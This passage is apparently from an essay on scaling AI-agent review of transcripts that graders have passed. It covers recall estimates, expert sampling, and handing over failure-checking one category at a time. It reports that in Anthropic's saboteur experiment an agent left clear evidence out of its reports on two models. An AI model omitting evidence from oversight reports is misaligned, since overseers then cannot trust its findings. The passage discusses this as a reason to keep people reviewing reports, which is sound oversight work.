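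In the example with 10,000 transcripts, an agent could reread all 9,800 that the grader had passed. Suppose it flags another 150, and experts confirm 70 of those as failures. Checking the 150 takes five hours, half as long as reading the random sample, and brings known failures to 190. If the estimate of 98 missed failures was right, 28 remain and recall has risen from 55% to 87%.

The company still needs experts to check that figure. With 28 failures left in 9,650 transcripts, a new random sample of 300 would contain none about 42% of the time. If it contained none, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 97 remaining failures, which would put recall as low as 66%. As the agent improves, experts have to read more transcripts to measure its remaining misses precisely, although a rough lower limit on recall may be enough for most decisions.

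Agents should probably take over reading flagged transcripts one type of failure at a time. They could start early with leaked passwords, which are easy to define, but should take over checking advice to suicidal users much later, because even psychiatrists disagree about what a good reply is. Before each handover, the company could compare the agent's verdicts with those of several experts on the same transcripts, including subtle failures that earlier graders had missed. If the agent agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, the company has little reason to keep paying people to read every flagged transcript of that type.

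Having an agent write the overall report is riskier. In Anthropic's saboteur experiment, the agent left clear evidence out of its reports on two of the models. Until agents write such reports reliably, a person should read the worst transcripts before signing off on a system. Experts could spend the time they save extending the threat model, where one new entry can lead to thousands of new automated tests.
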